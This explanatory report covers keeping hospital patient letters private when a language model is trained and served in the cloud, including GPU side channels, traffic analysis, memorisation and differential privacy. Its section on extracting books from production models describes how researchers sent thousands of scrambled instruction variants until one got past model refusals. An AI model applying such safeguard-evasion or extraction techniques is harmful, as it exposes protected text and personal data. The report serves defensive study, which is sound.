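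The team built a prototype on Google's cloud with TDX. The design doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures only the starting software, so its measurements overlap too little with the TPM's records. The design should stop the attacker with a server at home, but not a dishonest technician inside the data centre. It also assumes that a large provider would lose far more from being caught tampering with its own machines than it could gain.

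Chuang and colleagues report that, since they disclosed TEE.fail, some TEE users have been moving towards checks of this kind and towards accepting only named chips in known places. A list of named chips is the simpler measure for the hospital group, because it rents one server, for a week at a time, from a provider it has already vetted.

### Who must still be trusted

With all of this in place, the group no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the provider's remote administrators or its other customers. It still depends on a number of people and companies:

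- **The chipmakers.** AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA as well, must have designed the hardware and firmware correctly and kept their signing keys safe. The hospital cannot check either.
- **Whoever has the machine.** The provider must keep people with soldering irons away from it.
- **The authors of the software in the virtual machine.** A report faithfully records the hash of a program with a backdoor. If the training program writes patients' names to an unencrypted log, the provider can read them there.
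- **The group's own staff.** Those who run the key service decide which measurements it accepts, and one careless approval releases the letters.

TEEs also don't protect availability, since the provider can switch the machine off. And they leave some side channels open. The hypervisor can't read the data, but it can detect when the virtual machine pauses and measure how long operations take, and researchers have recovered secrets from this kind of information.

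On a rented machine, the group's most likely attackers are an intruder using a stolen administrator account and a dishonest remote employee. The protection is a real improvement against both and adds about one day to training. The group should pay for it if the qualified provider offers it, but should not choose a provider it would otherwise reject just to get it, because the provider's staff can still reach the hardware.

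### Computing without decrypting

Two families of mathematical methods remove the need to trust the chipmaker, because the provider never sees the data. Homomorphic encryption lets somebody calculate with encrypted numbers without the key. In a toy version, the group picks a secret number, 1,001. To encrypt a 1, it adds a random even number and a random multiple of 1,001: 1 + 6 + 17 × 1,001 = 17,024. In the same way, it encrypts a 0 as 0 + 8 + 25 × 1,001 = 25,033. To decrypt, it divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The provider can multiply the two encrypted numbers without knowing the secret. The product leaves a remainder of 7 × 8 = 56, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the correct answer for 1 × 0.

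But the remainder grows with each multiplication. Once it passes 1,001, decryption gives wrong answers, so the software has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers, which is slow. Real schemes also use far larger numbers. Chrapek and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that homomorphic encryption can take up to 10,000 times the normal computing time and data size. At that rate, a week of training would take about 190 years. The provider could also return a wrong result without the customer noticing, because homomorphic encryption does not by itself protect integrity.

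In secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a random-looking piece of the data. The number 37 might be split into 812 on one server and 225 on another, which add up to 1,037, or 37 after dropping the thousands. Each server can add its pieces of two numbers without contacting the others. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. The servers must also belong to organisations that will not pool their pieces.

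These methods have become faster, but they are still slow for language models. Puma, an earlier method cited in *Cachemir* (2026), took about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights. PermLLM, a 2024 method cited in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), took about three seconds per token with a model of similar size. A 500-token discharge letter would take about 42 hours at the first speed and 25 minutes at the second. More recently, *TurboFHE* (November 2026) spreads homomorphic encryption calculations over several GPUs.

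Even the faster of these methods is too slow for a ward that discharges dozens of patients a day. The methods make more sense for small calculations on very sensitive data, such as when several hospitals want to add up their cases of a rare disease without telling each other how many each has.

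## Sharing processors with other customers and projects

The hospital group rents a whole server for training, so nobody else uses those GPUs that week. In production, most of a whole server's capacity would sit idle. If the group discharges 200 patients a day and the model takes 30 seconds to draft each letter, the two GPUs running it work for 100 minutes a day, or 7% of the time. At 3 euros an hour per GPU, the pair costs 144 euros a day, of which only 10 euros pay for drafting letters. The group therefore has a reason to let another application use the other 22 hours, and cloud providers have the same reason to put several customers on one GPU.

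### Ways to share a GPU

| Method | How it works | What keeps users apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Programs take turns, often for 250 milliseconds each, and their data can stay in GPU memory between turns | The GPU's driver and address tables, which determine the memory each program may use |
| Hardware partitioning (NVIDIA's version is Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) | Each user gets a fixed share of the GPU's computing units and memory | Separate circuits for each partition, including its own part of the cache and its own memory controllers |
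| Containers | Each program runs in a package with its own files | The core of the host's operating system, which all containers share, along with the GPU driver |
| Virtual machines | Each user has a separate operating system, with a whole GPU or a virtual share of one | The hypervisor and the IOMMU |

Providers combine these methods. Time slicing and partitioning divide the GPU, while containers and virtual machines separate programs from the rest of the computer. A customer might get one container with one MIG partition.

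A GPU can read and write the server's main memory directly, so without a check, a customer could use one to read the memory of another customer's virtual machine. The IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) prevents this by looking up each of the GPU's requests in a table and blocking any address outside the memory assigned to that GPU. It doesn't check what happens inside the GPU's own memory, so it does little to protect two customers on the same GPU from each other.

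### ANSSI's rule

Recommendation 16 (R16) in ANSSI's guide is to dedicate physical GPUs to the AI system and not share them with other business applications. AI models may share a GPU only if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. If the organisation uses virtual machines, the hypervisors with access to the GPUs should also serve only the AI system, or at least have a hardware filter such as an IOMMU.

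Models trained on equally sensitive data may still need separate GPUs. Suppose the group trains a second model on patient letters and puts it on its public website to answer questions. Its data are as sensitive as the letter-drafting model's, but anyone on the internet can send it queries, so it needs stronger protection and should have its own GPU.

ANSSI says the rule is meant to prevent data leaks. Researchers have since shown that another user of the same GPU can also corrupt a model.

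### Leftovers and escapes

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so one program could read data left by another. On one AMD GPU, a chatbot with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct its answer. Manufacturers addressed the flaw with updates or newer chips that clear the memory. Trail of Bits did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs.

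The group doesn't share its training server, but another customer will get the machine afterwards. The contract's clause on secure erasure should therefore cover GPU memory as well as disks.

In 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud AI services use to connect containers to GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full rights over the host machine. The helper accepted settings from the container, so an attacker could use a malicious container to take over the host and read or change the data and models of every customer on that machine.

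The flaw compromised both confidentiality and integrity, and it did not depend on a particular GPU. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and published a notice on 15 July 2025, two months after receiving the report. On 18 July, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record.

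Keeping a machine off the internet doesn't prevent this attack, because the malicious code arrives inside the container. A hospital developer could bring it in by downloading a ready-made package of AI software. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier. Wiz recommends using at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine.

### Corrupted memory

Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges, arranged in rows. Reading one row over and over can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. A program taking turns with another user's program on the same GPU could change that user's model without permission to write to it.

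The team found only eight bits that flipped in the parts of memory it tested, but a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. A common 16-bit format stores a weight as a sign, a five-bit exponent and a ten-bit fraction. The damaging flip changed the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

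This was a failure of integrity, and the remedy at the time was error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. ECC is normally off on the A6000. Turning it on used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Lin and colleagues also expected MIG to block this attack, because it keeps users' data in separate memory channels. They saw no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory.

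ECC looks less reliable now. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 72,000 to 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with ECC off. *GPUHammer* had reported about 16. When so many bits flip, some are close together. ECC on these GPUs can repair one flipped bit in 16 bytes and detect two, but it may treat three as one and change the wrong bit.

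With ECC on, the team could crash an A6000 about once an hour. On a cloud machine that takes 18 minutes to recover, this would cause over five hours of downtime a day. The team also found one triple flip that ECC failed to report. After about four days of preparation, they used it to take control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on.

The takeover came from an ordinary program on a computer with no other tenants, so dedicating a GPU would not have prevented it, and the hospital must also control what software runs there. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the newer GPUs they tested, or on those with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres, so choosing such a GPU is the simplest protection for now. On older GPUs with ECC turned on, administrators can watch for a jump in corrected errors, although the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand. They may not be able to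 turn ECC on, since the team's cloud provider did not offer that option on three of the four models.

### Leaks between partitions

MIG has proved more secure, but its partitions still share some hardware. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an earlier discovery that the partitions shared a cache of memory addresses, which programs could use to signal to each other. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found another leak on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module.

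The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses data in the CPU's memory and moves the most-used data to the GPU's own memory. All partitions share the counters and the driver that moves the data. A program in one partition can therefore time its own data moves to infer what a program in another partition is doing.

The researchers could tell which language model a neighbour was running with about 90% accuracy. They could also estimate how many tokens it had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The token test used only 20 prompts and a small model that handled them one at a time, so token counts would probably be harder to estimate on a busy service. The attack breached confidentiality but did not recover any text.

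Two cooperating programs could also send about 8,500 bits per second from one partition to another. A malicious program hidden in the hospital's partition could smuggle out a 5-kilobyte letter in about five seconds, but it would need more than four years to smuggle out the 140-gigabyte weights file.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse. That is reasonable when a neighbour learns only the length of a letter, but less so for the hidden channel. The researchers propose separate counters for each partition and better separation in the driver. They also cite MIGraine, another recent attack that works even when the partitions belong to separate virtual GPUs. Giving each customer a whole GPU may not close every channel either, since *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*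 (2026) concerns leaks between separate GPUs in one server.

### Leaks through a shared model

Some leaks require only the ability to send queries. When many prompts begin with the same text, a service can save time by caching its intermediate results for that text and reusing them. A prompt that matches an earlier one then gets a faster answer, so an attacker can submit guesses and time the replies to learn what somebody else has asked. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites research in which malicious tenants used shared caches to reconstruct other people's prompts. A provider can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, though it then has to repeat some work.

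### What encrypted replies reveal

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a chatbot's answers without using the service. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they write them. TLS hides the text of each piece but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so an observer can work out the length of each piece, and often of each word. ANSSI warned in April 2024 (R17, on side channels) that an attacker might reconstruct a model's response this way. Weiss and colleagues used this information to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, in an early study summarised in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

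*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify a sensitive topic from the encrypted replies of 28 models. The researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They then trained programs to recognise the topic and tested them on 20 versions held back from training.

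The researchers projected how well an eavesdropper would do when watching 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of them, it could find half.

These projections are fragile because the test behind them was probably small. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in a test of that size is a rate of about four per 10,000 conversations. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught half the targets would be right about only one in ten of the conversations they flagged. The study shows convincingly that the topic leaks, but it can't show that mass surveillance would be free of false alarms.

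The team tried three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was harder to protect than most models. The score in the table combines how many targets the eavesdropper finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Countermeasure | Score without it | Score with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Does not hide timing |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
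| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length. Other providers declined to act or did not respond. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

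Microsoft's public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says the company's fix reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. That is plausible even though the score fell by less than five points, because three models that scored around 90% without any countermeasure produced almost nothing but false alarms in the 10,000-to-one projection.

A more patient attacker can do better against a specialised service. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and records the traffic from their own conversations. A language model then searches for text that would fit the victim's traffic. On medical conversations, this recovered about 80% of the content of prompts and 65% of the content of answers. These figures average several measures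 of similarity, so they aren't the percentage of words recovered correctly. The attacker could be a curious colleague with access to the network, which many hospital staff have.

The group would still have this problem if it ran the model on its own machines. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran small downloadable models on their own server. Using the encrypted traffic, they were 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering, and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request it had received. The attacker knew all the possible models and kinds of request in advance, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

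Techniques that speed up a model can add to the leak. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used this pattern to identify, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 prompts a user had sent.

The hospital can easily avoid this problem because a doctor doesn't need to watch a discharge letter appear word by word. The server can finish the letter, pad it to a fixed size such as 16 kilobytes and send it all at once. For 200 letters a day, that comes to 3.2 megabytes. An observer could still estimate the letter's length from the waiting time unless the server released every letter after the same delay, such as one minute.

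### When sharing makes sense

An attacker must run a program on the same hardware to corrupt a neighbour's memory or spy across partitions. Every customer of a public cloud can run one there from the start. Inside the hospital, an outsider would first have to break into one of the applications on the GPU, and would naturally choose the weakest. A poorly protected application sharing the GPU therefore gives an intruder a way to reach the letters, which is the best argument for ANSSI's insistence on equal security requirements.

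Sharing a processor also carries a risk when nobody is attacking it. *LLMs in Cloud* notes that a fault in one computing unit can silently corrupt the work of several tenants. A model that drafts medical letters could then give the wrong dosage with no error message.

At the prices assumed above, idle time costs the group 134 euros a day, or about 49,000 euros a year. The group can recover part of this without sharing the GPUs with other customers. A model that summarises X-ray reports and another that suggests billing codes both use patient data and serve only staff, so they could share the GPUs if the group protects them equally well. The canteen's demand forecast and tests of the next version of the letter model should run elsewhere. The group could also try a model with 7 billion weights, which would fit on a single cheaper GPU of its own.

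If several of the group's projects share a GPU, each should have its own virtual machine and, where the hardware allows it, its own partition instead of a time slice. The group should also turn on ECC and install toolkit updates promptly. Sharing with other companies is reasonable for development work on invented letters, as long as the code and passwords on the machine aren't sensitive either. For real letters, or a model trained on them, 49,000 euros a year looks like a fair price for keeping other customers off the GPU. A small clinic that can't afford this could rent a whole GPU from a qualified provider for an hour each evening and draft the next day's letters in one batch.

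## What a trained model carries out of the training environment

When the hospital group's week of rented training ends, the provider erases the letters, the key service refuses further requests, and the group copies the weights to production, where hundreds of doctors can query them. The group paid for the weights, so they have to leave the training environment. If the weights contain parts of the letters, those parts leave too, and the training environment no longer protects them.

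### Memorisation, extraction and membership

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. The text is extracted when somebody queries the model and it reproduces the text in its output, so a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

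A third risk is membership inference, in which someone works out whether a particular record was in the training set, without necessarily recovering any of its text. If a hospital trained a model only on psychiatric letters, finding out that a letter about someone was in the training set would reveal that they had been a psychiatric patient.

The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough to rule out coincidence, but shorter matches can mislead. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that production models fine-tuned on one author's novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and that the prompts were detailed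 plot summaries that often contained phrases from the book. But Cooper accepts the longest matches, of hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine. Cooper also agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, so the effect is real, but nobody knows its size.

A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so tests for leaked personal details need another way to guard against coincidental matches. Researchers plant known values, called canaries, in the training data and compare them with similar values they left out.

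### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. Two models complied. For the other two, the team sent thousands of variants of the instruction, with swapped letters and odd capitals, until one got past the safeguards. Then they simply kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

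| Model | Variants tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of the team's other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and the method failed at the first step on all four models.

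Downloadable models have no outside filters to get past. Cooper and colleagues had already extracted the same book, over 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the size the hospital group plans to adapt.

Famous books appear on the web in many copies, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would store a discharge letter that appears once. They do show that a model can store very long texts and that refusals are a weak barrier to extracting them.

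### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied a situation closer to the hospital's. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between one and 50 times. The attacker knew the text leading up to the address or number and asked the model to complete it.

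Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16% of the values that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size, leaked almost none of the values that appeared ten times and 62% of those that appeared 50 times. To check that repetition was the cause, the team trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 values at increasing frequencies. The extraction rate rose from zero when the values appeared once to 36% at five appearances and 90% at ten.

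The test somewhat favored the attacker, because the training included the task of filling in a missing private detail. The models also had more chances to memorize a value than the copy counts suggest. They went through the data three times, so a value with five copies appeared 15 times in training.

A patient with twelve admissions has twelve letters, all with the same phone number. Removing duplicate letters won't help, because the letters differ, so the group has to remove the phone numbers. It should remove them from the input as well as from the letters the model learns to write. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models that memorise personal details found only in their input, even when the task has no use for them.

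Earlier studies cited by Noor and colleagues found that memorisation also increases with model size and with the amount of context an attacker can supply. A model with 70 billion weights may therefore leak at lower counts than these small models, though no study in this group tested that.

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, depends heavily on how often the model was trained on that record. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models on random halves of large text collections. They judged whether a target model had been trained on a record by comparing how well it predicted the record with how well reference models trained with and without that record did. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a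 random training record above a random outside record, so guessing scores 0.5. Attacks on models of up to a billion weights scored between 0.55 and 0.70 after one pass through a typical amount of text. In another test, training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

Fine-tuning usually means several passes over a small dataset, which makes the attack close to perfect. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.98 to 1.00 against a fine-tuned model with a billion weights. These tests assumed a strong attacker, who had a second model trained on similar private data for comparison and also needed the probabilities that the target model assigns to words. ANSSI advises returning only plain text to users, without scores. This makes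 the attack harder for a doctor using the model but does nothing against someone who has copied the weights.

A high membership score does not show which details can be extracted from the model. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership attacks and extraction attacks, and in Noor and colleagues' tests a recent membership attack scored only 0.54 at predicting which values they could extract. The group would therefore have to test for both kinds of attack.

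### What may go into the training set

Training does not preserve each document's access rights, so ANSSI recommends training a model only on data that its users may legitimately see (recommendation R18). It also recommends that the project team decide, before training, which data go into the model and which stay in a store that can enforce access rights (R8).

Say a company with 2,000 employees wants an assistant that answers questions about human resources. It might sort its documents like this:

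| Document | Who may read it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook, leave rules | Everyone | Training set or look-up store |
| Pay bands for each grade | Managers | Look-up store |
| Salaries and appraisals | The employee, their manager, HR | Look-up store |
| Sick notes | The employee, occupational health | Look-up store, or left out altogether |
| Open disciplinary cases | Two investigators | Left out |

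Only the first row passes R18, because the training set can contain only what *every* user is allowed to read. If the company later opens the assistant to contractors who aren't allowed to read the handbook, it has to train a new model without the handbook.

A question about pay would then go as follows:

1. Maria, who manages a team, logs in and asks when a team member last had a pay rise.
2. The application passes her question and her identity to the store.
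3. The store searches only the documents that Maria may open and returns the relevant passage.
4. The application adds the passage to her question, and the model writes the answer.

If Paul from another team asks the same question, step 3 returns nothing, so the model has no salary to reveal. When Maria moves to another team, an administrator changes one entry and her next question gets a different result. A model trained on the salaries would need retraining after every such move.

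The common mistake is to let the application search with an account that can read everything, and to instruct the model to keep secrets from people like Paul. Such instructions work poorly against a persistent user, as the results on production models show. The store's search index also contains copies of the documents, so it needs the same protection as the originals. If the company keeps the assistant's answers for later retraining, the salaries will end up in the training set after all.

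The hospital group's plan fails R18 as it stands, because no doctor is entitled to read all two million letters. But the model only has to learn how the hospital's letters are organised and worded, since the facts in a new letter should come from the patient's current file, which the application supplies at run time. The model may be able to learn this from a few thousand letters, thoroughly stripped of identifying details. The group could also skip fine-tuning and put two or three example letters into each prompt. It should try this first, since doing so costs almost nothing and leaves no patient's data in the weights.

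### Training with noise

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of models that training might produce,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Pr is the probability over the randomness in training. If ε is small, training with or without a patient's letter produces any given model with nearly the same probability, so no one can learn much about that letter from the finished model. δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

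An ε of 5 gives a very weak formal guarantee. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a letter was in the training set. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 52% if ε is 0.1, 88% if it is 2, and 99.3% if it is 5.

The standard method changes each step of ordinary training:

1. The software picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it computes the gradient, the set of corrections to the weights that would make the model fit that record better.
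3. It shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, so an unusual letter can't pull the model further than the limit allows.
4. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight.
5. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

A separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all the steps and gives the final ε.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise had a typical size of 0.61 times the limit (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Noisy training needs such large batches so that what the sequences have in common outweighs the noise. If the limit is 1, a single gradient of that length, spread evenly over a billion weights, contributes about 0.00003 to each, too little to stand out from noise of 0.61. If all 518,000 sequences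 push a weight in the same direction, their contributions add up to about 16, and the model learns what they share.

VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, at an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation.

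However, the guarantee covers a single sequence, not a document or a person. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For something that appears in seven sequences, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> grows from about 7 to e<sup>14</sup>, or 1.2 million, which is no meaningful guarantee. The hospital group would have the same problem with a patient who has seven letters in the training data, so it should ask for a guarantee per patient, which requires more noise.

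### What the noise costs

VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart, and 6% for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. On easy school science questions, VaultGemma scored 52%, Gemma 3 1B 71% and GPT-2 51%. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

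Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that differentially private models also state more falsehoods. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and had another model check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 did almost as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though the real articles on these topics were written after GPT-2's training ended and VaultGemma had probably seen them.

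They also taught GPT-2 invented facts to see how often a fact must appear before a model trained with noise learns it. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each of 15 passes. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts at any frequency they tried. They tested only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough.

Fine-tuning with noise shows a similar exchange. With an ε of 5, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for values that appeared 50 times. That is far better than the guarantee promises, though a cleverer attack might do better than theirs. The models paid for it in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%:

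| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Limiting the gradients without adding noise lowered none of these models' scores by more than 0.2 points, and it raised VaultGemma's from 54.1% to 63.9%, but it did not reliably protect the data. For values that appeared 50 times, it raised Gemma 3's extraction rate from 62% to 83%. When VaultGemma was fine-tuned without noise, 46% of such values were extracted from it. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only Google's data, so it would not protect the letters of a hospital that chose VaultGemma as a base model.

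Marek and colleagues report that noise makes membership inference less effective but does not prevent it. With an ε of 8, their attack still averaged 0.73 to 0.78, and it scored higher when the private data resembled the original training text. With an ε of 0.1, it averaged just over 0.6 and reached 0.80 in individual tests. By definition, an ε that small should cap the score at about 0.55, so either the attack was picking up some other difference between the two groups of records or the noise was not protecting the data as it should. A weaker attack, without the second model trained on private data, scored close to 0.5 at both values of ε.

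It is acceptable for a model that drafts letters to forget trivia, but not to follow its input less reliably. Noise would make the most sense if the group had to train on letters from which it could not remove identifying details.

### Anonymised and synthetic data

A discharge letter can still identify a patient after names are removed. A letter about a 34-year-old woman with a rare metabolic disease, discharged on 3 March, may fit only one person in the city. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, proposes three criteria for anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Data that fail any of these criteria need further analysis. The EDPB warns that detailed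 records about individuals are the easiest to re-identify, and discharge letters are very detailed.

The group can replace exact ages with ranges, shift dates and leave out rare diagnoses. These changes remove little that the model needs, because it is learning the form of a letter. They still reduce harm if the letters fail the strict test, since a passage without a name or phone number is less useful to whoever extracts it.

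Synthetic letters are meant to describe nobody, but a model trained on real letters can copy real details into the ones it writes. ANSSI warns that attackers may recover original information from synthetic data too. Training the generator with differential privacy solves this in principle, because the guarantee also covers everything made from its output. The synthetic letters would still contain the generator's errors. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights to write articles about AI, the share of correct claims was 37.7% without differential privacy and 31.6% with it (ε = 8), slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before any fine-tuning. Errors in training letters, such as an invented drug interaction, would be more serious than errors in those articles.

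Letters that staff or a program invent without using real ones carry no such risk to patients. They are a good choice for testing software, and CNIL suggests using fictitious data for this purpose. But a model trained only on invented letters may not learn how real ones are written.

### Leaving the records where they are

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their letters. A coordinator sends each hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own letters and sends back the change in the weights. The coordinator averages the changes and starts the next round. For a model with 70 billion weights, each hospital would have to receive and send 140 gigabytes per round, so hospitals would normally train only a small set of added weights.

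The letters stay where they are, but the updates can reveal their contents. A small model might predict a patient's length of stay as *w*<sub>1</sub> × age + *w*<sub>2</sub> × previous admissions + *b*. For one patient, the correction to each weight is the prediction error times that weight's input, and the correction to *b* is the error itself. If the coordinator receives corrections of 35.5, 2 and 0.5, it can divide the first two by the third and learn that the patient is 71 and has had four admissions. An update based on thousands of letters combines many such products, which makes them much harder to separate, but an update based on a few letters may still reveal much of what they contain.

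Encrypting the connection, as CNIL recommends, stops outsiders from reading the updates, but the coordinator can still read them. The hospitals can also split their updates into random-looking pieces, as in multi-party computation, so that the coordinator learns only the total. However, the coordinator can then no longer spot a hospital that sends poisoned updates. Neither measure changes the finished model, which can memorise letters from every hospital and goes back to all of them. Federated learning lets hospitals that are not allowed to share records train a model together while each keeps its own, but they would still need to strip identifying details from the letters or add noise. A single hospital group that already holds all its letters gains little from federated learning.

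### Whether the model is personal data

If a model counts as personal data, the GDPR applies to the weights file itself. A company that hosts the file needs a contract binding it to the hospital's instructions, and transfers outside the EU need a legal basis. In France, the host of a model trained on patients' letters would probably also need HDS certification. If the model is anonymous, data protection law doesn't restrict where it can be hosted.

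European regulators have disagreed about whether language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they don't, because a model's weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. On that view, the GDPR applies to a model's inputs and outputs but not to merely storing the model. Sinha and colleagues similarly deny in a footnote that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy.

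The EDPB took a different view in December 2024, writing in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must judge case by case whether anyone could obtain the data by means reasonably likely to be used (EDPB, 2024). A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. CNIL's test, which requires evidence from attacks, follows this approach. In copyright law, a German court went further and held that text memorised in OpenAI's model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026.

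The extraction experiments support the EDPB's position. It is hard to maintain that a model file holds only statistics about word fragments when a short prompt can make the model reproduce a 300-page book. Hamburg's argument fits most training records better, since most are never reproduced, but a hospital can't tell in advance which ones will be.

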